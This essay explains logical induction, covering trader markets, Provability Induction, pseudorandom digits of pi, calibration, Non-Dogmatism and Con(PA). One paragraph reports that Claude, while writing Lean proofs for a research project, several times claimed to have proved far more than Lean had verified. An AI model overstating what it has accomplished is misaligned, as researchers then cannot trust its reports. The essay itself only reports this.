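The part of the program that chooses prices does not use the released theorems. It limits the combined trader's gains in every world, even those where 1 + 1 is not 2. The theorems affect the prices only through the traders' budgets, by determining which losses are still plausible and which traders can afford to keep trading.

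Suppose the two traders from the example each have a budget of $1 and keep their formulas, but bet on a new sentence every day. Every sentence is a theorem, and the deductive process releases it before the next day. On each of the first five days, the price is 40 cents and the second trader loses 18 cents, so it has 10 cents left after the fifth day.

On the sixth day, the second trader can no longer afford to sell 0.3 shares at 40 cents, so the price at which the orders balance rises to 50 cents. The first trader buys 0.2 shares at that price. The second trader's formula calls for selling 0.6 shares, but that could lose 30 cents and the trader has only 10, so the program cuts the order to a third. When the sentence proves true, the second trader loses its last 10 cents, and the first trader has gained the dollar that the second has lost. From the seventh day on, only the first trader's formula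 affects the price, which is 70 cents.

If these were the only traders, the price would stay at 70 cents no matter how many of the sentences turned out to be theorems. In the full program, new traders keep joining, including one that buys sentences of this kind at any price below 99 cents. As it gains money and its opponents run out of theirs, the price rises further. The same mechanism eventually corrects a persistent price of 91 cents on "the nth digit of pi is 7", if the digits show no pattern that a trader could use.

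### What the computation costs

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for their program. The time depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and possible prices, which they leave open because they wrote their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They describe the result as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

If the combined trader bets on 300 sentences and the program considers only ten possible prices for each, there are 10³⁰⁰ lists of prices to try. Checking budgets can also be slow, because the program as described finds a trader's worst loss by going through every plausible combination of truth values, and each additional sentence can double the number of combinations. Better search methods could avoid some of this work, but the program would still have to simulate a growing collection of traders, each with its own time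 limit.

Mike Shulman, another commenter on Yuan's post, pointed out that there is also no way to direct a logical inductor to look for evidence about a chosen statement. It assigns prices to whatever sentences its traders bet on. Logical induction does not answer Savage's question of how a theory of probability could allow for the effort of thinking, because it has no way to decide which calculations are worth doing.

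Some recent research uses logical inductors as models without trying to make them faster. *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a project with Anson Berns on when one logical inductor has good reason to trust another, as a model of when people can justifiably trust AI systems. The researchers worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote proofs in Lean. The post warns that its author had not yet read the Lean proofs or the exact theorem statements, and that checks had several times revealed large gaps between what Claude said it had proved and what Lean had verified. As with the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the risk is that Lean correctly checks a proof of the wrong statement.

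A faster program would still leave one problem. The price of every provable sentence converges to 1, but no program can calculate, for every sentence, how long this will take. Suppose one could. Given a sentence and a margin, it would name a day after which the sentence's price always stays within that margin of 1, provided that the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether PA proves any given sentence by running two searches side by side:

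1. Look for a proof of the sentence in PA.
2. For the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day after the named one on which the price is still outside the margin.

If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it is not provable, the probability the inductor assigns it converges to a limit below 1, because logical inductors are non-dogmatic. That probability eventually stays outside one of the smaller margins, so the second search succeeds. Together, the two searches would therefore decide for every sentence whether PA proves it, which no program can do.

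## Logical induction on provable and refutable statements

A logical inductor over PA agrees with classical logic in the limit on every sentence that PA proves or refutes. The sentence's price converges to 1 if PA proves it and to 0 if PA refutes it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by describing traders who would exploit the market if prices did not converge this way.

The price has to settle, because a trader could profit if it didn't. If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, the trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 20 cents per round without ever owning more than one share. The price of a provable sentence cannot settle below $1, because a trader could then profit by buying a share every day, like the one that exploited a fixed price of 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2". If PA refutes the sentence,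 the price cannot settle above 0, because a trader could profit by selling a share every day.

A program that only waited for proofs and disproofs would reach the same limits, so the advantage of a logical inductor is in the prices it assigns before a proof or disproof arrives.

### Provability Induction

Provability Induction, a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, is about infinite lists of sentences. Suppose a program can write down the nth sentence on a list in time polynomial in n. If PA proves every sentence on the list, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 1 as n grows. If PA refutes every sentence, the price converges to 0. The proofs and refutations can be of any length.

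For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove that it always does. For each n, PA does prove "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", because it can prove the result of any computation that halts. Suppose also that the deductive process releases the proof for input n on day 10ⁿ. Provability Induction implies that, from some day on, the inductor prices the nth sentence above 99 cents on day n, long before the proof appears.

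To see why, suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share at such a price, say on day 50, and wait until day 10⁵⁰, when the share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader would then buy the next share priced below 90 cents, wait again, and so on. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never risk more than 90 cents, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

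The trader does not need to know why the sentences on the list are true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and the inductor to his colleague G. H. Hardy. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could trust new ones that he could not yet prove.

PA does not prove the general statement "for every n, the output is 0, 1 or 2", so its price converges to a limit below 1, even though the price of the nth case on day n converges to 1.

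Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form a list of the same kind, so the inductor must also learn to price two new sentences correctly each day. The same reasoning applies to the list of the 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th sentences and so on, so the inductor must learn to price sentence n² correctly by day n.

Provability Induction does not apply to "the output on input n is 0", because this may be true for some n and false for others. But the prices of the three possible outputs must add up to about $1. If they were 20, 30 and 40 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 90 cents, and exactly one share would eventually be worth $1. Similarly, if exactly three of seven sentences are true, their prices must add up to about $3, even if nobody can tell which three. Prices can satisfy these constraints without being accurate.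 For example, an inductor may price each of the three outputs at about 33 cents until it has better information.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in a comment on Yuan's post that logical inductors can also detect some analogies between areas of mathematics. Suppose two lists contain hard statements about different kinds of object, and the nth statements on the two lists are usually both true or both false. The probabilities that the inductor assigns to the two nth statements will then converge, except where it can predict how the statements differ. Mike Shulman replied that few of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as two lists that match entry by entry.

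### Which digits of pi get 10 percent

The abstract of *Logical Induction* states that if late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10 percent for large n. But a trader can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so that digit is not hard to predict on day n.

Standard series for pi gain a fixed number of digits with each term, so the first n digits require roughly n terms. A long run of 0s or 9s could force a program to calculate further before the nth digit was certain, but Kurt Mahler proved in 1953 that pi differs from every fraction with a denominator q of 2 or more by more than 1/q⁴². The nth digit changes only at fractions with denominator 10ⁿ, so calculating pi to slightly more than 42n digits is always enough.

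Provability Induction applies, for example, to the list whose nth sentence is "the nth digit of pi is 7" if that is true, and "the nth digit of pi is not 7" otherwise. A program can generate the nth sentence in polynomial time by computing the digit, and PA proves every sentence on the list. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore converges to $1 as n grows. The prices of a sentence and its negation must add up to about $1, so the price of the negation converges to $0. If the price of "the nth digit of pi is 7" on day n stayed near 10 cents, a trader could exploit it. Another theorem in the paper, Persistence of Knowledge, implies that the prices stay close to these limits on all later days.

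The 10 percent result applies to digits whose positions grow much faster. The body of the paper uses as its example the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. In the function's usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a tower of exponents made of seven 2s, minus 3. Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* reports a record of 314 trillion digits, which took one server nearly four months. For every n, the sentence "digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is 7" is short and PA either proves or refutes it, but from n = 4 onwards no known method can determine which.

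The digit positions come from the Ackermann function because it grows so fast that the market's program, like the traders, should be unable to compute the digits in time. With positions of the form 10ⁿ, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit would come up on day 100. Known methods cannot compute these digits in time polynomial in n, but the market's program may run for far more than 10ⁿ steps on day n. If its prices contained information about digits it had computed, traders could use that information, and 10 percent might no longer be the best estimate.

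Stam Nicolis, another commenter on Yuan's post, suggested testing logical induction against algorithms that extract one digit of pi without storing the earlier ones. These algorithms save memory, but the known ones still take at least about n steps to find the nth digit, so they are too slow to compute the digits at the Ackermann positions.

### Sequences that look random

The 10 percent figure comes from a theorem about lists of decidable sentences that look random. The theorem uses selection rules, which give each sentence a weight from 0 to 1, such as 1 for every second sentence and 0 for the rest. A rule must run in polynomial time, and its weights must add up to infinity. The weight for the nth sentence may depend on market prices up to day n, as long as it varies continuously with them.

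Let wᵢ be the weight of the ith sentence, and let tᵢ be 1 if PA proves that sentence and 0 if PA refutes it. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every selection rule,

(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

converges to p as n grows. In other words, no rule can pick out sentences that are true more often or less often than the rest. The theorem states that if a program can write down such a list in polynomial time, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. Provability Induction is the special case where p = 1, since every selection from a list of theorems contains only theorems.

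Suppose a list of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, but the market keeps pricing each one at 15 cents. A trader can sell shares at that price. It has to pay $1 for about one share in ten, or 10 cents per share on average, so it gains about 5 cents per share.

The trader must also limit its possible losses. If it sold a share every day, it could have thousands of open sales before anyone had computed the first digit. In some plausible worlds, all the sentences whose shares it sold are true, and it would lose 85 cents on each. The trader in the proof therefore sells one share at a time and waits for the deductive process to settle that sale before it makes the next.

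The definition of pseudorandomness guarantees that, in the long run, the sentences the trader sells are true no more than a tenth of the time, because its sales form a selection rule.

Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the digits of pi at the Ackermann positions are pseudorandom. A better-known conjecture is that pi is normal in base 10, which means that each digit makes up a tenth of the expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. In 2016, Yuan called this conjecture wide open. Even a proof of normality would not justify the assumption, because the Ackermann positions are so rare that all the digits there could be 7s without affecting the overall frequencies. The 10 percent result therefore depends on the pseudorandomness assumption. If some selection rule could find Ackermann positions where 7 was more common, the inductor's prices would have to reflect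 that.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, the 2015 paper on reasoning with a deadline, contains an earlier version of this idea. In it, Garrabrant and colleagues ask what probability a program should give to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. Each further arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s. The first two numbers begin with 2 and 7, but Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third.

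Under Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 percent for 1 and less than 5 percent for 9. The law is a theorem for the powers of 3. The number 3ᵏ begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀(3) is less than log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows. Every number 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3, so 0.301 is a sensible probability that its first digit is 1 for someone who cannot compute the digit.

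A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these sentences converge to log₁₀(2) and it runs within a time limit. The limit can grow very fast, but no faster than a function with some fixed number of arrows. Each number in the test has one more arrow than the last, so the numbers soon become too large to compute within the limit.

One could pass this test simply by writing 0.301 into the program. The generalised Benford test prevents this by requiring the correct probability for every "irreducible pattern". This is an infinite set of decidable sentences that a program can recognise within the time limit, and whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. More precisely, suppose a selection program that is k bits long picks out sentences from the set. Among the first m that it picks, for every m of 3 or more, the share that is provable must differ from p by less than

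c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant that works for all selection programs. Tosses of a real coin would satisfy this condition with probability 1. That the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern is a conjecture, like the assumption about pi.

The paper's algorithm passes the generalised test by searching for a suitable class of similar sentences. To assign a probability to a sentence, it tries a range of values. For each value, it considers short programs that define a class containing the sentence. It then uses other programs to select subsets of that class that also contain the sentence, and checks whether the share of true sentences in each subset differs from the value. It outputs the value for which some short program defines a class that performs best on these checks.

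For example, the class could be all the sentences of the form "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". But a class has to contain sentences that the algorithm can already settle, or there are no known frequencies to compare. This is difficult in practice for the Benford sentences, since only the first two are easy to settle. The guarantee again holds in the limit, as the available time grows and the algorithm can eventually settle any given sentence.

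The paper also asked whether one program could pass the generalised test and converge to coherent probabilities for all sentences, including independent ones. Logical inductors achieve something close to both, but in a different setting, where each sentence gets a new probability every day.

### Calibration and correlated clusters

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the statements they call 80 percent likely are true, and similarly for other probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. Their result covers any list of decidable sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, and it concerns the probability that the inductor gives the nth sentence on day n. If infinitely many sentences get a probability close to 80 percent, and the share of them that is true converges, then it converges to about 80 percent. If the share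 does not converge, it still returns to about 80 percent infinitely often.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without having good judgment. If only 70 percent of the statements they gave 80 percent have come true, they can improve their record by giving 80 percent to some statements that are certain to be true. A stronger theorem rules this out. For any selection rule of the kind described above, the average price of the selected sentences minus the share of them that are true converges to 0 if it converges at all. If a rule selected only the statements that were certain to be true, their average price would be too low.

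The convergence condition is necessary because sentences can be correlated. The paper's example is a list divided into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in the kth cluster are all true if the Ack(k, k)th digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who cannot predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50 percent.

After four clusters the list has 1,111 sentences, and 1,000 of them belong to the fourth. At least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true if the fourth digit is even, and at most 10 percent are true if it is odd. The same happens at the end of every later cluster, so if even and odd digits both keep occurring, the share of true sentences swings back and forth forever. A forecaster who always says 50 percent will look badly calibrated most of the time, even though no better forecast was available.

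Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem on pseudorandom lists to cover this case. The extended version requires the frequency of true sentences to converge only for selection rules that pick a limited number of sentences before the earlier ones can be decided. Such a rule can take only a few sentences from each large cluster, so about half of its choices are true in the long run if the digits are unpredictable. The inductor's prices for the sentences then converge to 50 cents. If a selection is sparse enough that a polynomial-time program can determine each result before the next sentence comes up, the average error converges to 0 even if the share of true sentences does not converge.

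The theorems on calibration and frequencies all assume that the sentences are decidable. The trader that sells at 15 cents shows why. If it sold a share in a sentence that is independent of PA, the sentence would remain true in some plausible worlds and false in others forever, so the trader could never close the sale. Because it can have only one open share at a time, it could never sell another.

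The theorems therefore do not guarantee that 80 percent of all conjectures priced at 80 cents are true. They do not apply to a list that keeps including independent sentences, and it may be unknown whether they apply to a list of unsettled conjectures.

### No guarantee for any particular day

All of these results describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. They do not determine how a logical inductor should price a particular digit on a particular day. If we change all of a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0, the result is still a logical inductor.

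To prove this, suppose some trader exploits the original market. A second trader can store the original prices for the changed days and use them wherever the first trader's formulas refer to those days. After the last changed day, it places the same orders as the first trader. Their total gains differ by at most a fixed amount, so the second trader exploits the changed market. The argument also works in the other direction, so either both markets are logical inductors or neither is.

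A market could price "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7" at 91 cents for the first billion days and still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

The specific program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe does limit each trader's winnings, but only weakly. Suppose the trader that sells at 15 cents is number 10 on the program's list and never loses more than $1. The earlier calculation limits its winnings to 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144. Winning 5 cents a share, it would need about 123,000 sales to reach that limit. With the Ackermann digits, it would also have to wait for the deductive process to settle each sale before making the next. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed their traders to make the proofs simple, and that cleverer traders could exploit some of these mistakes faster.

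They concede that their results hold only in the limit, or "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds)", and that people may disagree about how much such results achieve. But they argue that logical induction should be compared with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, not with practical algorithms. Solomonoff's method, the algorithmic probability on which Demski based his random theories, combines the predictions of every possible program. No computer can do this, but many practical methods in statistics and machine learning similarly combine several predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones.

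This is a reasonable defence of logical induction as an ideal that practical methods might approximate, but Solomonoff's theory gives a stronger guarantee about errors. He proved in 1978 that if a computable random process generates the data, the expected total of his predictions' squared errors is finite, with a bound that depends on the length of the shortest program for that process. *Logical Induction* gives no comparable bound on the number of wrong prices. Limiting a trader's winnings doesn't provide one, because while a cautious trader waits for one sale to settle, the market can misprice any number of other sentences.

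Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since no program can calculate for every provable sentence how long its price will take to approach 1. Useful deadlines may still be possible for particular kinds of sentences, such as those about digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how fast prices can converge for a given amount of computing time. They also suggest an experiment, which they had not carried out, to test whether prices come to follow logical patterns in practice. It would cover a narrow area of mathematics, use only very fast traders, and find approximately stable prices with standard optimisation methods.

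## Logical induction on independent and unsettled statements

PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation, so no proof or disproof ever corrects a logical inductor's price for Con(PA). The price still converges, because the argument that the price of a decidable sentence converges applies to every sentence. Two theorems, Limit Coherence and Non-Dogmatism, restrict its limit.

### Limit Coherence

The Limit Coherence theorem states that the limiting probabilities of a logical inductor over PA are coherent. By Gaifman's theorem, they are a weighted mixture of the completions of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove coherence by checking three conditions. Provable sentences must have limit 1, refutable sentences limit 0, and if PA proves that A and B are not both true, the limit for "A or B" must be the sum of the limits for A and B. Only the third condition constrains independent sentences.

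For example, Con(PA) can hold in two mutually exclusive ways. Either PA + Con(PA) is consistent, or PA is consistent and PA + Con(PA) is not. Suppose the prices of these two cases settle at 70 and 20 cents, while the price of Con(PA) settles at 85 cents. Once the deductive process has released the theorems that connect the three sentences, a trader can sell one share of each case for a total of 90 cents and buy one share of Con(PA) for 85. In every plausible world, the share it owns is worth what it owes on the other two, so it keeps the 5-cent difference. It can repeat this trade every day, so if the two cases settle at 70 and 20 cents, Con(PA) has to settle at 90.

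Some of the theorems about finite days also cover independent sentences. Suppose a program can write down three lists of sentences in polynomial time, and for every n PA proves that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. For large n, their prices on day n add up to about $1, even if PA never settles which one is true. Another theorem, Preemptive Learning, says that if the price of the nth sentence on a list reaches 60 cents on day n or later for every n, then for large n the price on day n is already close to 60 cents or higher. The only requirement on the list is that a program can write it down in polynomial time.

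### Non-Dogmatism

Non-Dogmatism states that a sentence's limiting probability is above 0 if PA does not refute it and below 1 if PA does not prove it. An independent sentence therefore has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a trader that starts with $1 and watches the price of one sentence. The trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. Each purchase uses at most half of the remaining money, so the trader never loses more than $1. If the price converged to 0, the trader would keep buying shares without limit. After twenty purchases, for example, it would be at least $19 ahead in any world where the sentence is true. Some such world always remains plausible, because PA does not refute the sentence. The trader's plausible net worth would therefore have no upper limit, and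 the trader would exploit the market.

The same trader prevents the price from converging to $1 by buying shares of the negation. For Con(PA), it buys shares of "PA is inconsistent", which is false but stays true in some plausible worlds.

Bayes' theorem never moves a probability away from 0 or 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended reserving these values for logical truths and falsehoods. He called the advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A logical inductor can break this rule on any finite number of days, since Non-Dogmatism constrains only the limit of a statement's price.

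A theory with infinitely many axioms can have probability 0 even if each axiom has a positive probability. If a reasoner gave each axiom a probability of 1/2 and treated them as independent, the first ten would all hold with probability 1/1,024, and all of them with probability 0. A stronger theorem, Uniform Non-Dogmatism, rules this out. If a program can list a set of sentences consistent with PA, the probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is.

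One such set starts with Con(PA) and Con(PA + Con(PA)), and each later sentence asserts that PA plus all the earlier sentences is consistent. All of these sentences are true if PA's theorems are, so the set is consistent with PA. PA proves none of them, and each is stronger than the last. The inductor can assign lower probabilities to later sentences, but the probability it assigns to at least one of them being false does not approach 1.

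### The Occam bounds

Non-Dogmatism does not determine how far from 0 and 1 an independent sentence must stay. The Occam bounds relate this distance to the sentence's complexity. Let κ(A) be the number of bits in the shortest input that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print the sentence A. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that

- the limiting probability of A is at least C · 2^(−κ(A)) if PA does not refute A;
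- the limiting probability of A is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(A)) if PA does not prove A.

The same C works for every sentence, so each extra bit of complexity halves the guaranteed distance. That distance is only a minimum, so a complicated sentence may well have a limiting probability near 1/2.

The theorem does not give a value for C, so it does not give a numerical bound for any particular sentence. Suppose the shortest description of Con(PA) has 1,000 bits. The limiting probability of Con(PA) would then be at least about C × 10⁻³⁰¹ and at most 1 minus the same amount. Even if C were 1, these bounds would exclude almost no probabilities. C also depends on the inductor and the choice of general-purpose computer, so a value calculated for one inductor cannot be used for all of them.

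### What an inductor expects of PA

For any computable function f, such as f(n) = Ack(n, n), the sentence "no PA proof of 0 = 1 has f(n) or fewer symbols" is a finite version of Con(PA). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of this sentence on day n converges to $1 as n grows.

The result follows from Provability Induction:

1. For each n, only finitely many strings have f(n) or fewer symbols, so a computer could in principle check them all.
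2. PA is consistent, so the check would find no proof of 0 = 1. PA proves the results of finite computations, so it proves the nth sentence.
3. A program can write the nth sentence quickly, because it only has to describe f and does not have to calculate f(n).

The inductor therefore assigns these sentences probabilities near 1 long before anyone could carry out the checks. But Con(PA) covers proofs of every length, and PA does not prove it, so its limiting probability is below 1.

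Suppose the inductor's probability for Con(PA) converges to 0.9. For every particular length, the limiting probability that PA has a contradiction of that length or shorter is 0. The remaining 0.1 is assigned to completions of PA in which the length of the "proof" of 0 = 1 is greater than every ordinary number. No theorem of PA rules out such extra numbers. The limit for Con(PA) would be 1 only if the inductor's limits satisfied Gaifman's condition in this case, and no program can approximate coherent probabilities that satisfy the condition in general.

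A mathematician who is 90 percent confident in Con(PA) presumably thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone could one day write down a contradiction, whereas the inductor gives practically no probability to a contradiction of any length specified in advance. Most mathematicians are more than 90 percent confident, because they think that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, and true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. The inductor lacks this reason because the deductive process supplies only what follows from the axioms, which does not include the claim that they are true.

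The finite result also holds for other theories. For example, if ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA learns to expect no contradiction in ZFC within f(n) symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues call these results unimpressive on their own, because a program could obtain them by assuming that every theory, even an inconsistent one, is consistent until someone finds a contradiction.

Logical inductors do better on lists of inconsistent theories. For example, let the nth theory be PA plus the axiom "the output on input n is 3", where the output is that of the earlier slow program, which outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Every theory on this list is inconsistent, but finding the contradiction may require running the program to the end. The price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n still converges to $1.

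Doubt about Con(PA) can affect an inductor's predictions about itself. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, describes an inductor with one extra instruction, which is to set all prices to 0 forever if the released theorems ever contradict one another. PA is consistent, so the inductor never carries out this instruction. But PA proves only that the limiting price of a trivial truth such as "0 = 0" is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The inductor's expectation of that limiting price, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible values, therefore converges to its limiting probability for Con(PA). If that probability is 0.9, the expectation converges to 0.9, even though the price itself converges to 1.

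Garrabrant asked whether a different inductor over PA could avoid the mismatch. A reader proposed one, then found a false step in the proof and concluded that the construction was probably broken. The same reader sketched an argument that, for large n, conditioning on Con(PA) does not change the inductor's expectation of its own price for a sentence on any later day that a program can compute. If the argument is right, the doubt affects predictions about the limiting price but not about the price on any such day.

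### Adding Con(PA) as an axiom

Someone who accepts Con(PA) can condition the inductor on it. The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at $1. The cap is needed because early prices may be badly wrong. If "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, the conditional price would be $12 without the cap.

By the Closure Under Conditioning theorem, the prices conditional on Con(PA) form a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA). All the theorems about logical inductors then apply with the larger theory in place of PA. Under these prices, Con(PA) and everything that follows from it get a limiting probability of 1.

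Conditioning on Con(PA) raises the probability of Con(PA + Con(PA)), but not to 1, because PA + Con(PA) does not prove its own consistency. If the two statements have limits of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, conditioning on the first raises the second to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Conditioning on the first n axioms of a list on day n gives a logical inductor over PA with the whole list added, provided that a program can write the list in polynomial time. Gödel's theorem applies to that theory as well.

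Conditioning on "not Con(PA)" works equally well, because PA + not Con(PA) is also consistent. The resulting inductor assigns probability approaching 1 to the claim that PA has a contradiction and, for every computable f, to the claim that the contradiction is longer than f(n) symbols. These claims are compatible because the theory allows the contradiction's length to be larger than every ordinary number. The theorem gives no reason to add Con(PA) rather than its negation, so the inductor's user needs a separate reason for choosing one.

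In their shorter 2017 account, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that non-dogmatic beliefs are easy to condition on sentences nobody has yet proved or disproved, while dogmatic beliefs can cause problems. A reasoner that gave "not Con(PA)" a probability of 0 would have to divide by zero to condition on it.

One can go further and start with no axioms. A universal inductor, defined in *Universal Inductors*, assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. To use it for PA, one treats each bit as the truth value of a sentence, conditions on the bits for the theorems proved so far, and reads off the probabilities of the other bits. *What are Universal Inductors, Again?* explains that the same inductor can be used this way for ZFC or any other theory.

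An inductor can also learn from observations by conditioning on them. Suppose we add symbols b₁, b₂, … to the language of PA, where bₙ means that it rains on the nth day of some year. PA's axioms do not mention these symbols, so every possible weather record is independent of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probability of every finite record is greater than a fixed positive constant times the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. If a program can compute the weather pattern, conditioning on a long enough record therefore leads to good predictions. Con(PA) has no similar record. The only observations are failures to find a contradiction, and conditioning on them changes nothing in the limit because the inductor is already certain of each one.

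### Programs that halt and programs that do not

A program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 halts exactly when it finds one, so the results on consistency are closely related to results on halting. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program halts. A logical inductor cannot do this either, but in many cases it can assign good probabilities to whether a program halts.

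Suppose a list of programs can be generated in polynomial time, and every program on it halts. Then the price of "the nth program halts" on day n converges to $1, even if the programs take far longer than n steps to finish. This follows from Provability Induction, because each program's run is a finite computation, so PA proves that the program halts.

For programs that run forever, the results depend on what PA can prove. If PA proves that each program on the list never halts, the probability of "the nth program halts" converges to 0. If PA does not prove that a program never halts, the limiting probability that it halts is above 0, by Non-Dogmatism. For the program that searches for a contradiction in PA, this limit is 1 minus the limiting probability of Con(PA), so it is 0.1 in the example.

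Logical inductors satisfy a weaker guarantee for programs that never halt when PA cannot prove this. For any computable function f, the probability that an inductor assigns on day n to "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0. An inductor may therefore keep assigning 10 percent probability to the claim that a program will halt, while assigning almost none to the claim that it will halt within any number of steps computable in advance.

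The difference between the two kinds of program comes from PA, so a faster inductor would not remove it. A stronger theory such as ZFC can prove that more programs never halt, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove this for every program that never halts.

### Two inductors can disagree forever

Any two logical inductors over PA converge to the same probability for every sentence that PA proves or refutes, but their limiting probabilities for Con(PA) can differ. For any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, some logical inductor over PA has that fraction as its limiting probability for Con(PA).

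We can make the price of Con(PA) converge to 0.9 by adding one trader to the program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe. When the price is p dollars, the new trader buys 0.9 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. It has no budget limit, so the program never reduces its orders.

1. On each day, the new trader gains (0.9 − p)(1 − p) in worlds where Con(PA) is true and loses (0.9 − p)p in worlds where it is false. If we average these results with weights 0.9 and 0.1, we get (0.9 − p)², which is never negative.
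2. The program still chooses prices at which all the traders together gain less than $1 in every world. The original traders together never lose more than $2 in a plausible world, so the new trader is never more than $3 ahead in one.
3. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, because PA does not settle Con(PA). The daily amounts (0.9 − p)² therefore add up to at most $3, which is possible only if p converges to 0.9.
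4. The new trader's losses are also limited. Its gains where Con(PA) is true are at most $3 and the weighted average is never negative, so it loses at most $27 where Con(PA) is false. The original traders can therefore gain at most $28 together, and no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

If we replace 0.9 with 0.1, we get a second inductor whose limit is 0.1. Both inductors satisfy every theorem about logical inductors over PA. We could equally have chosen a limit of one in a billion, which shows why no single constant C in the Occam bounds works for all inductors.

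The method fails for decidable sentences, as it should. If PA proved the sentence, worlds where it is false would stop being plausible, and nothing would limit the new trader's losses or gains in those worlds.

The two inductors' probabilities for Con(PA) differ by a factor of nine. *Universal Inductors*, a 2016 post, posed as an open question whether, for any two inductors over the same theory, some fixed factor limits how much their probabilities differ on every sentence. Every inductor gives each independent sentence a positive probability, so such a factor exists for any single sentence, but the factors might grow without limit over infinitely many sentences.

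Averaging cannot always settle a disagreement between logical inductors. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives an example of two logical inductors over PA whose average is not a logical inductor. The nth sentence in the example states that the first inductor prices that same sentence below 50 cents on day n. The first inductor's prices for these sentences converge to 50 cents. Traders with enough time to compute those prices cannot exploit the second inductor, so its prices converge to $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. The average is therefore close to 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A trader can buy when the average is near 75 cents and sell when it is near 25, gaining about 25 cents each time.

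All the sentences in this example are decidable, and the failure is in the prices on finite days. The average of two inductors' limiting probabilities is always coherent, and some other inductor might still converge to it.

### P versus NP before anyone knows its status

An inductor's limiting probability for P ≠ NP is 1 if PA proves the sentence, 0 if PA refutes it, and strictly between 0 and 1 if it is independent of PA. Nobody yet knows which case holds. Knowing the limit would settle the question, but knowing the prices on finitely many days would not, because an inductor may price P ≠ NP at 99 cents for a billion days in any of the three cases.

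Convergence and Limit Coherence apply in all three cases. For example, PA proves that if P = NP, then NP = coNP. The rightmost equation means that any problem whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time also has such proofs for its "no" answers. The limiting probability of NP ≠ coNP is therefore at most that of P ≠ NP.

If P ≠ NP is true, Provability Induction also gives some information about it, even if it is independent of PA. P = NP if and only if some program can decide in polynomial time, given a network and a number k, whether the network contains k people who are all friends with each other. Let Aₙ be the claim that every program of at most n symbols fails, for some network and k, to give the right answer within sⁿ + n steps, where s is the size of the network's description.

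P ≠ NP is equivalent to the claim that Aₙ holds for every n. If Aₙ is true, a finite computation can confirm it by finding, for each of these programs, a network on which the program fails. PA then proves Aₙ. So if P ≠ NP is true, PA proves every Aₙ, and the price of Aₙ on day n converges to $1. The price of P ≠ NP itself may still converge to less than $1, as with Con(PA).

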